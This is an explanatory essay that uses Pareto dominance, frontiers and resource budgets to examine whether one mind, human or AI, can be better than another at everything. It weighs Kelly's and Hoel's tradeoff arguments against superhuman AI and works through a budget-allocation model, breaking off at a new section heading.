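# Pareto frontiers, resource budgets and dominance between minds

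## Capability profiles, dominance and budgets

There are two common ways to compare the minds of people, animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One gives each mind a single number, such as an IQ score, and treats the mind with the higher number as smarter. The other scores each mind on many tasks, and ranks one above another only if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The difference matters most if abilities compete for the same resources, as they seem to when time spent practicing chess can't be spent practicing the violin. If improving one ability takes resources from others, can one mind still be better than another overall?

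The writer Kevin Kelly, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have all disputed the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which a machine could rank above a human. Much discussion of superhuman AI (roughly, a machine that outperforms people at all or nearly all mental work) assumes some such ranking. If no such ranking exists, forecasts and warnings about "smarter-than-human" machines need restating before anyone can judge them.

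### Three minds and three tasks

Take three minds, A, B and C, which have sat the same three tests, with invented scores:

| Mind | Chess (rating points) | Recall (words remembered out of 100) | Translation (correct sentences in an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 1700 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 1500 | 95 | 70 |

Each row is a *capability profile*: the list of a mind's scores on a stated set of tasks, one score per task. The tasks over which the comparison runs are the *task set*. Higher is better in every column. (For a task where lower is better, such as a race against the clock, a minus sign in front of the score puts this right.)

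*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives estimates for several AI systems on eight dimensions. Semantic memory, language and social cognition came out among the strongest, and object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, among the weakest. This order was largely the same across systems, but their overall levels differed.

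In the table, A scores higher than B at chess and translation, and the two tie on recall. A therefore *dominates* B, meaning that it scores at least as high on every task in the set and higher on at least one. In symbols, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the two minds' scores on task i, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j. The definition comes from multiobjective optimisation, the mathematics of choosing under several goals at once, where it is called Pareto dominance after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) states it for quantities to be minimised, so its inequalities point the other way.

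A dominates B despite the tie on recall. Emmerich and Deutz also define a more demanding relation, the strict component order, which requires a win on every task, so A does not satisfy it. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of the wins. A would still dominate B if it had led by one translated sentence and tied on the rest.

Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A is better at chess and translation but C remembers 35 more words. Two minds are *incomparable* if each beats the other on some task in the set. B and C are also incomparable, because B is better at chess and C is better at the rest. "Incomparable" can't mean "about equal", because then A would equal C and C would equal B, so A would equal B, which it dominates.

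Dominance is a *partial order*, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. It otherwise works like an ordinary ranking: no mind dominates itself, no two minds dominate each other, and if one mind dominates a second, which dominates a third, then the first also dominates the third. Two different minds may have the same profile, in which case neither dominates the other.

A *total order* ranks every pair, and any single number computed from a profile (an *index*) produces one. The crudest index adds up the three scores, which gives A 2150, B 1800 and C 1665. This puts B above C even though neither dominates the other. Such extra rankings depend on how much each goal is judged to be worth. Emmerich and Deutz describe the difference between total and partial orders partly in terms of when that judgement is made. Someone who wants a total order has to make it at the outset, for example as a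 set of weights, while someone who works with the partial order can look at the undominated options first and bring in preferences afterwards.

### What a budget adds

The example has so far ignored the resources needed to reach these scores. A *budget* is the resources a mind may use, such as computation, memory, training data, time, energy or money. Here the budget is 1,000 hours of training, and we assume that the three rows of the table are the only profiles any mind can reach in that time. A mind's *allocation* is how it divides its hours among chess, recall and translation.

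The *Pareto frontier* at a given budget is the set of attainable profiles that no other attainable profile dominates. In the example, the frontier consists of A's and C's profiles. B's profile is not on it because A's profile dominates it and is attainable with the same 1,000 hours.

A mind with A's profile would have to give up 500 rating points and 20 sentences an hour to get C's memory. A mind with B's profile can first improve without giving anything up, because it has been using its hours poorly. By using them better, it could move to A's profile, gaining 300 rating points and 50 sentences an hour while keeping all 60 of its words. So even where abilities trade off, the tradeoff binds only a mind that has no such improvements left.

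A frontier is defined relative to a stated budget. With 2,000 hours, the list of attainable profiles would be different, and the frontier would probably move. Dominance, by definition, compares two profiles regardless of the resources each required.

In *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, Truong and Truong (2026) also use "dominance", but to compare one agent's possible courses of action by the losses each accumulates under conflicting objectives.

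### Why the tasks need no common unit

The table mixes rating points, words and sentences. We can establish that A dominates B without deciding how many words are worth a hundred rating points, because dominance only compares chess with chess and recall with recall.

Replacing every score in a column with a strictly increasing function of that score, meaning any rule that always turns a higher score into a higher one, leaves the set of undominated options unchanged. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*. The proof uses the fact that if φ is strictly increasing, then x ≥ y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and x > y exactly when φ(x) > φ(y), so every comparison in the definition of dominance has the same result as before. Each task can have its own φ, as long as all the minds share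 it.

Chess ratings are a useful test because they can be converted into winning chances. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes the Elo system, in which a player rated r beats a player rated s with predicted probability 1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400)). If we replace the chess column with each mind's chance of beating an opponent rated 1500, A has 0.95, B 0.76 and C 0.50. A still dominates B and is still incomparable with C. However, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C in rating points (300 against 200) but smaller in winning chances (0.19 against 0.26). Changing the scale therefore changes how much better A is at chess, but not whether it is better.

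The ranking an index produces depends on how its columns are scaled. The plain sum put B above C mainly because chess ratings run into the thousands. A common fix rescales every column so that the worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The averages are then 0.67 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.13 for B, so B drops from second place to last. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out that this fix implicitly assumes difficulty is uniform along the scale. In that paper's setting, where lower values are better, a step from 0.9 to 0.8 has to count as the same achievement as a step from 0.2 to 0.1, and usually nobody has checked that it is.

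The contrast also appears in optimisation software. *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions* (2026) describes an experiment that applied monotonic transformations to the objectives, which preserve the dominance relations between solutions. Random search did as well as before, but the other search algorithms did somewhat worse under the more extreme transformations.

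Some methods rank more pairs than dominance does, still without using units. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the contestants. Their example is a contest among three agents in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis, each scored differently. A majority vote over the table above would put A over C and C over B, each by two tasks to one. Unlike dominance, this method requires a decision about how many votes each task gets. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) applies a similar idea to abstract agents that earn rewards in different environments. The comparison depends only on which environments each agent does better in, so leading by 10,000 units of reward in one environment helps an agent no more than leading by 0.00001.

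The rescaling result can fail without the word "strictly". Suppose the examiners grade recall as pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 words. All three minds pass, so the record no longer shows C's one advantage over A, and A now dominates C. A test so easy that everyone gets full marks has the same effect. Coarse tests can therefore show one mind dominating another when finer tests would show that the two are incomparable.

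A would also dominate C if recall were removed from the task set, so a claim of dominance means little unless it specifies the tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that headlines about AI and human ability contradict each other partly because the verdicts depend on the mix of tasks in a benchmark and on which humans served as the reference.

### Many abilities, tradeoffs and "smarter than"

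Arguments about whether one mind can be smarter than another often run three claims together:

- Abilities are many. Skill at one task is a different thing from skill at another, and it takes several scores to describe a mind.
- Abilities trade off. At a fixed budget, a gain on one task costs something on another.
- No mind is smarter than another. The comparison is meaningless, or it never comes out in anyone's favour.

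The table shows that the last of these does not follow from having many abilities. Chess and recall are separate abilities in it, since C has the best memory and plays the worst chess. A still dominates B, so "smarter" has a clear meaning for that pair on this task set. Having many abilities makes incomparable pairs possible, such as A and C, but doesn't guarantee that every pair is incomparable.

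*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point against Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's writer at each of these, and so is far better at playing centre field, however many skills the job involves. The essay leaves open whether machine intelligence will turn out to be one ability or a bundle of them, and its reply to Kelly works either way.

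The example does support a weaker conclusion, that no mind is the *smartest*. No mind dominates A or C, but neither of them dominates all the others. This still allows many minds to be ranked against each other. For example, B ranks below A.

A related dispute concerns how general human intelligence is. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that it is specialised: people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and poor at, or incapable of, many others, such as echolocation. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, has publicly argued over this point with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). They disagree about how wide a range of tasks a human mind can cover, which is a separate question from whether one mind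 dominates another. If the table had a fourth column for echolocation and all three minds scored zero, A would still dominate B.

A tradeoff between abilities does not by itself rule out dominance. In the example, the profiles of A and C trade off at 1,000 hours, yet A dominates B. Someone who believes in tradeoffs could fairly reply that B is off the frontier and is just a badly trained mind. If two minds are on the same frontier, neither can dominate the other, by the definition of a frontier. If their budgets differ, the definitions leave open whether one dominates the other.

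## The argument from tradeoffs against a mind superior to humans

Some sceptics argue that no machine will be better than people at everything, because abilities trade off against each other. None of them has set out the whole argument. Its parts come from three writers responding, directly or indirectly, to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might follow once machines match human intelligence.

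Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value. Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay of 2017 on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept, and that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. Hoel built on Kelly's essay a few months later, in a post he has since republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He proposed a broad "No Free Lunch principle": adapting a brain, an organism or a neural network to do one thing well handicaps it at something else. (The name comes from a theorem about search and learning algorithms, but Hoel says he doesn't want to rely on the theorem directly.)

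Put together, the argument has three stated premises:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and no single quantity measures it (Davis, Kelly and Hoel).
2. These abilities trade off, so no mind can be the best at all of them (Kelly and Hoel).
3. A specialist beats a generalist at the specialist's own task (Kelly and Hoel).

The conclusion, in Kelly's words, is that "no one entity will do all we do better".

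### Many abilities

Davis objects that Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence and then relies on them. He thinks that without this idealisation there is much less reason to expect machines to go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. We can measure a machine's processing speed or memory size, but we don't know how such quantities relate to intelligence. Davis makes no claim about tradeoffs, and he doesn't say that superhuman AI is impossible.

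Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He thinks the argument doesn't need the single dimension, and quotes Bostrom's remark that a mind's abilities could be represented as a surface in a multidimensional space. Bensinger prefers a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which avoids the word "intelligence". Chalmers supposes that people build a system that programs better than they do, that this system can build a still better programmer, and so on. If programming ability goes along with various reasoning abilities, those will grow too.

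This version avoids Davis's objection, but it depends on abilities improving together. If getting better at programming made a system worse at physics or social skill, repeated self-improvement would produce a brilliant programmer that was bad at much else. Bensinger treats this as an open question. He expects advanced AI to specialise to some degree, for example by learning electrical engineering before impressionist painting.

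Kelly draws a stronger conclusion from the same premise. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence supports any ranking. He notes that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. This is a good argument against a total order, but it doesn't make "smarter" meaningless for every pair, as the baseball example in Edward Felten's Princeton CITP essay showed.

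A reader of Felten's essay objected that we know the component skills of playing centre field and can measure them, but nobody has an agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence. This is as much a problem for Kelly, who predicts that no machine will ever dominate humans, as it is for anyone who claims that one does.

Kelly's essay also contains a counterexample. He lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might exist, and the first is a mind like a human's but faster. Such a mind would do as well as a human on untimed tasks and better on at least some timed ones, so it would dominate the human mind.

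Davis would be unimpressed by this mind because he thinks running faster only saves time: a machine can do whatever a machine ten times as fast can do, if people are willing to wait ten times as long. Bensinger replies that saving time is exactly the ability Bostrom worries about. A community of artificial scientists running at a million times human speed could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. He grants that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery first required someone to build a huge particle accelerator. Davis and Bensinger seem to agree about what a slow machine could eventually do, but they disagree about whether deadlines matter.

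Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concede the premise that intelligence is not a simple scalar (a single number). In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the book's online supplement, they cite Davis on this point and write that animal intelligence isn't a simple scalar either, yet humans still far outdo chimpanzees. Kelly's squirrel example suggests that such a gap doesn't even require dominance, because people have an enormous advantage over squirrels despite being worse at remembering acorns.

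### Tradeoffs and specialists

Kelly presents the tradeoff as an engineering maxim. A Swiss army knife does many things passably but none very well, and he expects the same of a general-purpose mind.

Hoel argues by analogy with evolution. He imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than any organism now living there. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel writes that one can define such a creature but not construct it. He thinks the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells a funny story, factors huge numbers and instantly finds two matching pixels in television noise.

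Both examples use the best performance on each task, or even perfection, as the standard. Superiority to humans requires much less. Let hᵢ be the human score on task i and mᵢ the highest score any existing mind reaches on it, so hᵢ ≤ mᵢ. The mental counterpart of the superorganism has to score above mᵢ on every task. A mind that dominates humans only has to score at least hᵢ on every task and more than hᵢ on one.

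Human performance is far lower on many tasks, as Hoel himself points out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's total performance over all possible problems, with simpler problems given more weight. Hoel says even Einstein would score poorly on this measure, because most possible problems are ones people are very bad at. So the superorganism may well be impossible, but this doesn't show that a mind superior to humans is impossible too.

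One of Hoel's readers similarly argued that whatever tradeoffs exist haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at solving a huge variety of problems. The reader added that there may be a boundary where every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but that humans could be a long way from it.

Hoel drew some evidence from AI, where engineers had found it notoriously hard to get a neural network trained on one task to do well on another. He also cited a comparison by the AI researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues in which no program did well across a range of computer games. But those programs were simple, and Hoel grants in a later note on the essay that single agents can now do very well at multiple tasks. Such failures were never strong evidence of a general limit, since a program can do badly at two tasks simply because it is badly designed.

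The premise about specialists is more secure, at least if the specialist and the generalist have the same resources. But a generalist can lose to a different specialist at each task and still beat humans at all of them. An Olympic decathlete would lose the 100 metres to a sprinter and the shot put to a shot-putter, but is still better than most people at all ten events.

Hoel also predicts that specialists would outcompete any broad general intelligence. He says narrow neural networks are already replacing people, who are the generalists. If he is right, his prediction gives people little reassurance. The pseudonymous blogger Kaura, who answered Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, asks who would build the specialists and make sense of their output. Kaura expects a general AI to do both better than humans could. This reply assumes a machine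 that is already better than people at such work, so it can't show that one is possible. It does show that having specialists wouldn't be enough to keep humans ahead of such a machine.

### The two missing premises

Suppose that abilities do trade off, as Kelly and Hoel say. To conclude that no machine will do everything better than humans, we still need two more premises:

4. Humans are on the Pareto frontier, so they can't get better at one task without getting worse at another.
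5. Any rival faces the same frontier.

If humans are on the frontier and a rival faces the same frontier, the conclusion follows from the definition of a frontier, because no attainable profile dominates one that lies on it. If humans are off the frontier, a rival could beat them by using the same resources better, just as mind B in the earlier table could have moved to A's profile without extra training. If the rival faces a different frontier, humans could use their resources perfectly and still lose to a mind with more resources or better materials.

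Kelly comes close to stating the premise about humans when he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He adds that nobody has shown that the limit lies beyond us. Kaura identifies this premise as the core of the disagreement and notes that Kelly offers no positive evidence for it, only a lack of evidence for the opposite view.

### Are humans on the frontier?

The best reason to think that organisms lie on or near the Pareto frontier is natural selection. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) describes an organism by its traits, such as size and shape, and supposes that it must perform k tasks. Its performance on task i is pᵢ, and its fitness is a function f(p₁, …, pₖ) that increases with each performance. The function varies between niches, since speed matters more in some and endurance in others. But if one organism performs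 better than another at every task, it is fitter in every niche. Selection therefore tends to eliminate organisms that others dominate and leave those on or near the frontier.

Biologists use this idea to look for tradeoffs in data. If performance on each task falls with distance from the ideal form for that task, and falls in the same way for every task, the frontier in the space of traits is a line segment for two tasks and a triangle for three, with a specialist at each corner. Sheftel and colleagues relaxed these assumptions and found that the edges usually become mildly curved. As an illustration, they fitted a curved triangle by hand to the wing shapes and body masses of 108 bat species.

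Citing this work as proof that humans are on the frontier would be circular, because the theory assumes that evolution has already driven organisms toward it. *ParTIpy* (2026), which presents software for finding such shapes, lists this among the method's assumptions. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype* (2025) applies the theory to people, treating individual brains as compromises between specialised cognitive strategies, but its framework also assumes a population that has already adapted.

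A close fit between the data and a predicted shape could be independent evidence, but biologists dispute the fits. Critics have argued that many are spurious, partly because related species resemble each other through shared ancestry. Adler, Tendler and colleagues call these criticisms "baseless" in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. A 2022 review of the theory's use for neurons, *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, accepts that shared ancestry can lead to errors and says a newer algorithm accounts for it.

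Sheftel and colleagues list several reasons why organisms can miss the frontier even if the fits are sound. A population may be so small that chance outweighs selection, or it may lack the necessary genetic variation or time. It may also be stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse although a much better design exists further away. *Defying Darwin's Demon* reports that, in experiments on yeast, a lack of suitable mutations kept the populations from reaching the best combinations of traits, at least in the short term. It argues that the general approach to detecting tradeoffs is insufficient if organisms are mostly not on the frontier.

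A second line of evidence comes from attempts to make people smarter. If a better memory had no drawbacks, people would probably have evolved it already. Suppose a brain has 100 units of some resource to divide between memory and attention, and its score on each is the square root of the units it spends there. An even split gives 7.07 on both, and is the best split if the two matter equally for survival. A drug that shifts 20 units from attention to memory raises the memory score by 1.30, to 8.37, but lowers the attention score by 1.59, to 5.48. Because each extra unit adds less than the one before, any move away from the even split lowers one score by more than it raises the other.

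Real drugs partly fit this picture. Stimulants such as amphetamines and modafinil tend to help people with low initial ability, but often do little for people with average or high ability, or even worsen their performance. Too much focus can be as bad as too little. But the people who benefit were evidently not at their best compromise before taking the drugs. The example also assumes a brain with exactly 100 units, so it doesn't apply to a mind with more.

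In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask anyone proposing a human enhancement why we haven't already evolved it if it would be an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer, and each also weakens the premise that humans are on the frontier.

One answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns the figure is 60%. That much energy was hard to supply when food was scarce. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. Our ancestors may have made good use of the resources they had, but more are available now. The demands on us have also changed, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a modern person might gain from a greater capacity for abstract symbols even if it meant losing some sense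 of smell.

Another answer is that evolution could not have reached the improvement, for instance because doing so would have required a tool or material no organism could use. In that case, humans were never on the frontier of what is physically possible.

The remaining answer is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, while people want other things. Kaura similarly argues that our ancestors depended on their groups, so being likeable could matter more to them than reasoning well, and that human brains devote a good deal of capacity to things a machine built for science or engineering could do without.

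I think this last answer does the most damage to the premise.

Natural selection can push a species toward the frontier only for tasks that affect its survival and reproduction. In the earlier table, C was on the frontier because of its memory for words, but A dominated it when the tasks were just chess and translation. Humans could likewise be on the frontier when the tasks include finding food and getting along with a group, but well short of it on mathematics or programming.

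### Savants

Savants, people who combine an extraordinary skill with marked difficulties elsewhere, seem to be examples of a tradeoff. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limits, but who had trouble remembering faces because they looked different to him with every change of expression. Researchers have also reported savant-like skills in healthy volunteers after switching off particular areas of the brain with magnetic pulses.

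According to Kaura, Hoel cited savants too, and compared abilities to coupled sliders, where pushing one up mostly pulls others down. Kaura reads the evidence the other way, because mental abilities correlate positively in most people. Some savants also function well in general, which is hard to explain if their skill necessarily weakens other abilities. Kaura suggests that an unusual brain occasionally has a better design that evolution, with its small steps, would not have found, though disrupting a brain far more often just impairs it.

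Savants are weak evidence for either side, because a savant is by definition someone with both a skill and a deficit. People with the same skill and no deficit are called gifted instead, so we can't learn how often a skill comes with a deficit by counting savants. The positive correlations are better evidence, since they hold among people in general. They count against the idea that everyone is on one shared frontier, because anyone who scores below somebody else on every test is not on it. They don't rule out tradeoffs within each person, since some brains may work better than others overall.

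The magnetic-pulse experiments, if they hold up, also provide evidence both for and against the argument. They suggest that one skill can suppress another, but also that a healthy brain contains abilities it normally can't use. A mind that could turn the suppression on and off would have both skills.

### Would a machine face the same frontier?

Kaura thinks an artificial system might make many tradeoffs temporary by turning its modules on and off to suit the task, whereas a person whose good memory interferes with creativity is stuck with the conflict.

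Kaura also lists physical limits that apply to brains but not computers. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better, but human neurons are close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Signals between distant areas of the brain travel slowly, and connections use energy. Bensinger quotes Bostrom's estimate that light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. These figures describe components and don't show that anyone can build a mind that uses those components well, but they make it unlikely that a machine would have the same limits as the brain.

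Kelly doesn't believe in a shared frontier either. He argues that the material a mind runs on strongly affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time, and that only something very like human tissue will produce very human-like thought. This gives him a separate argument for his conclusion, because machines' frontier might then lie beyond ours for some tasks and short of it for others.

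Kaura concedes that humans may do human-style reasoning more efficiently than silicon ever could, but replies that a machine only has to produce results and can do so in its own way. A capability profile records only results. A translation test, for example, counts correct sentences regardless of how the translator arrived at them. Kelly would therefore have to name a task on which thinking like a human earns a score that no machine can reach by other means, and he doesn't name one.

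Some limits apply to every mind. One of Kaura's readers pointed out that sorting N items takes at least on the order of N log N operations (this holds for methods that compare items), and that noisy data limit what anyone can learn from them. But a shared limit only prevents a machine from overtaking humans if humans are already close to it. The reader of Hoel's essay who brought up lizards compared this to the speed of light, which nothing can exceed but which still allows machines to be very fast by human standards.

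### No best mind at a fixed budget

The argument does establish a limit on minds with the same budget. Suppose that, at a given budget, the best possible chess player and the best possible memory require different training, and no attainable profile has both top scores. Then no mind with that budget, human or machine, is the best at everything.

In his later note, Hoel stands by his principle and still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible, although he now expects to see AI of human-equivalent generality in his lifetime. At the start of the essay, he defines a superintelligence as something next to which humans would seem like children, or even ants. His principle gives good reason to doubt that any mind could be the best at everything, but a mind would only need to be far enough ahead of humans to meet his definition.

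## How tradeoffs at one budget coexist with dominance across budgets

Biologists have faced a similar question about animals. Food that a bird turns into eggs can't also keep it alive through the winter, so birds that lay more eggs should survive less well. Yet the individuals that breed the most are often the best survivors. In *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986), Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this by comparing animals to households. A family that spends more of its income on a house has less left for a car. But families with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some families have much more money than others.

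The same reasoning applies to minds. Abilities can compete for resources inside every mind while one mind is still better than another at everything.

### The acquisition and allocation model

Let A be an individual's budget and B the share of it that goes to one trait. (These are the biologists' letters and have nothing to do with minds A and B in the earlier table.) The two traits then receive

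R = BA and S = (1 − B)A.

The model assumes that R and S add up to A, so an individual with a fixed budget loses one unit of S for every unit it adds to R.

The covariance of R and S describes how the two vary across a population. It is positive if individuals who spend more than average on one trait also tend to spend more than average on the other. To calculate it, take the average of R × S and subtract the average of R times the average of S. Write Ā and B̄ for the average budget and share, and σa and σb for their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary. If budgets and shares are independent, meaning that someone's budget tells us nothing about how they divide it, then:

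- the average of R × S is [B̄(1 − B̄) − σb²] × [Ā² + σa²]
- the average of R times the average of S is B̄(1 − B̄)Ā²

Subtracting gives

cov(R, S) = B̄(1 − B̄)σa² − Ā²σb² − σa²σb².

Differences in budget raise the covariance through the term B̄(1 − B̄)σa², and differences in allocation lower it through the two terms that contain σb². Suppose the average budget is 100, the average share is 0.5 and σb is 0.1. If σa is 50, the covariance is 625 − 100 − 25 = +500. If σa is 10, it is 25 − 100 − 1 = −76. The sign changes when σa is about 20, where budgets and shares both vary by about 20% of their averages.

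Four people are enough to produce both results. They divide their practice time between chess and the violin, and their budgets are either very unequal (50 or 150 hours) or nearly equal (90 or 110 hours):

| Person | Share spent on chess | Unequal budgets: chess and violin hours | Similar budgets: chess and violin hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 20 and 30 | 36 and 54 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | 54 and 36 |
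| Cat | 0.4 | 60 and 90 | 44 and 66 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 90 and 60 | 66 and 44 |

The correlation between chess hours and violin hours is +0.67 when budgets are unequal and −0.60 when they are similar. The tradeoff is the same in both columns, since everyone gives up an hour of violin for each extra hour of chess.

Suppose hours turn into skill in the same way for everyone. With unequal budgets, Cat and Dan each dominate both Ann and Ben but are incomparable with each other. With similar budgets, Cat still dominates Ann, who divides her time in the same way, and Dan still dominates Ben. But Cat is now incomparable with Ben, and Dan is incomparable with Ann. So one person can dominate another even in a group where the two skills are negatively correlated.

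### Why differences between people don't reveal tradeoffs within them

All four people face a tradeoff between chess and violin, but a researcher who compared only people with unequal budgets would find that the better chess players are also the better violinists, and might conclude that there is no tradeoff. To find it, the researcher would have to watch one person change how they divide their time, or compare people with the same budget, such as Ann and Ben.

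In *Exploring psychological tradeoffs*, Dong, Baral and colleagues (2026) introduce psychologists to Pareto frontiers and warn that findings about differences between people don't carry over to changes within a person, or the other way round, except under restrictive assumptions. They add that a negative correlation doesn't prove a tradeoff. For example, if a school admits any child who excels at either chess or the violin, the two skills will tend to be negatively correlated among its pupils even if they are otherwise unrelated.

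However, they also suggest looking for tradeoffs where two desirable traits are negatively correlated, reasoning that positively correlated traits grow together and don't compete. In the model, this rule can miss a real tradeoff. Their other test has a similar weakness. They see evidence of a tradeoff between speed and accuracy if nobody is both very fast and very accurate, and consider the tradeoff unsupported if many people are both. But people with large budgets may be both fast and accurate even though each of them would make more mistakes if they hurried. Both tests work better on people with similar budgets.

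A psychologist can study the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by asking the same person to hurry. Shifting a brain's resources from memory to reasoning is much harder, and nobody knows how to measure the brain's total budget.

### How large a budget dominance requires

The same model tells us how much more one mind needs in order to dominate another. Let minds 1 and 2 have budgets A₁ and A₂, and let s₁ᵢ and s₂ᵢ be the shares they spend on task i. Assume that the score on each task rises with the resources spent on it, in the same way for both minds. Mind 1 then scores at least as high as mind 2 on task i exactly when s₁ᵢA₁ ≥ s₂ᵢA₂, which we can rewrite as A₁/A₂ ≥ s₂ᵢ/s₁ᵢ. Dominance requires this on every task, so the largest of these ratios decides the matter:

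A₁/A₂ ≥ the maximum over all tasks of s₂ᵢ/s₁ᵢ.

If the two minds divide their budgets differently, this condition is also sufficient, because a mind that meets it must do strictly better on at least one task. If they divide their budgets identically, any larger budget is enough.

Each mind's shares add up to 1, so mind 2can't spend a smaller share than mind 1 on every task. The largest ratio of mind 2's share to mind 1's is therefore at least 1. This means a mind can't dominate a mind with a larger budget, and two minds with equal budgets and different allocations are always incomparable. Kelly and Hoel are right about equal budgets, but their conclusion no longer follows once the budgets differ by enough.

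Take a specialist who spends 90 of 100 hours on chess and 10 on the violin, and a generalist who always splits the time evenly:

| Generalist's budget (hours) | Generalist's chess and violin hours | Result against the specialist's 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 and 10 | Specialist dominates, with a tie on the violin |
| 100 | 50 and 50 | Incomparable |
| 170 | 85 and 85 | Incomparable |
| 180 | 90 and 90 | Generalist dominates, with a tie at chess |
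| 200 | 100 and 100 | Generalist dominates and wins both |

The generalist needs 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times the specialist's budget to dominate, and beats the specialist at both tasks with anything more. The specialist spends so little of its time on the violin that it needs 0.5/0.1 = 5 times the generalist's budget to dominate, and more than that to beat the generalist at both tasks.

The sceptics' case gets stronger as the number of tasks grows. Suppose one mind spreads its budget evenly over 10 tasks and a rival spends 90% of its own on one of them. To match the rival's spending on that task, the first mind needs 9 times the rival's budget. With 100 tasks, it needs 90 times the rival's budget. If tasks had nothing in common, the budget needed to dominate every specialist would quickly become enormous as tasks were added.

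### What the condition assumes

The condition takes both allocations as given. Someone with 1,000 hours who spends 960 on chess and 40 on the violin still loses at the violin to a generalist with 100 hours. A mind that spends nothing on a task can't dominate one that spends something on it, whatever its budget. But a mind that can choose its allocation freely needs only a slightly larger budget than its rival to dominate it. It can match the rival's spending on every task and spend the remainder on any of them, assuming that copying the rival takes no extra resources.

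The scores also have to rise with resources. If practice beyond some point makes a player worse, for example through exhaustion, a larger budget could lower the score. If scores reach a ceiling, extra practice only brings ties, and a smaller budget than the formula gives may be enough. As long as scores keep rising, the shape of the returns doesn't matter. An extra hour may add much less skill than the previous one, but whoever spends more hours still scores higher.

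Minds may also differ in how efficiently they use resources. A mind that gets twice as much out of every hour needs only half the budget. If its efficiency varies by task, the tasks it does least efficiently may determine how large a budget it needs. This is the strongest version of Kelly's point about human tissue. If a machine were a tenth as efficient as a brain at some task, it would have to use ten times the resources to match the brain at that task.

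The assumption that matters most is that no resource helps with more than one task. Reading is an exception, since it helps someone study both chess openings and music theory. Suppose that every mind spends a fraction c of its budget on resources like this, which help equally with all its tasks, and divides the rest among the tasks. If c is 0.6, the specialist with 100 hours has 60 + 36 = 96 hours supporting chess and 60 + 4 = 64 supporting the violin, while a generalist with 100 hours has 80 supporting each. To dominate, the generalist now needs only 1.2 times the specialist's budget, down from 1.8, and the specialist needs 1.25 times the generalist's, down from 5.

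The effect is much larger with many tasks. A generalist that spreads its budget over 100 tasks has 60.4 hours' worth behind each, so it needs 1.6 times the budget of the 90% specialist to match it, rather than the 90 times it needed before. However many tasks there are, the generalist never needs more than 1/c (here about 1.7) times the specialist's budget, because it puts at least the fraction c of its own budget behind every task and a specialist can't put more than its whole budget behind one.

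So the extra resources one mind needs to dominate another depend heavily on how much different tasks have in common. Researchers can measure this in language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) because they can fix a network's size and training data and vary only what it learns.

### Languages competing for one model

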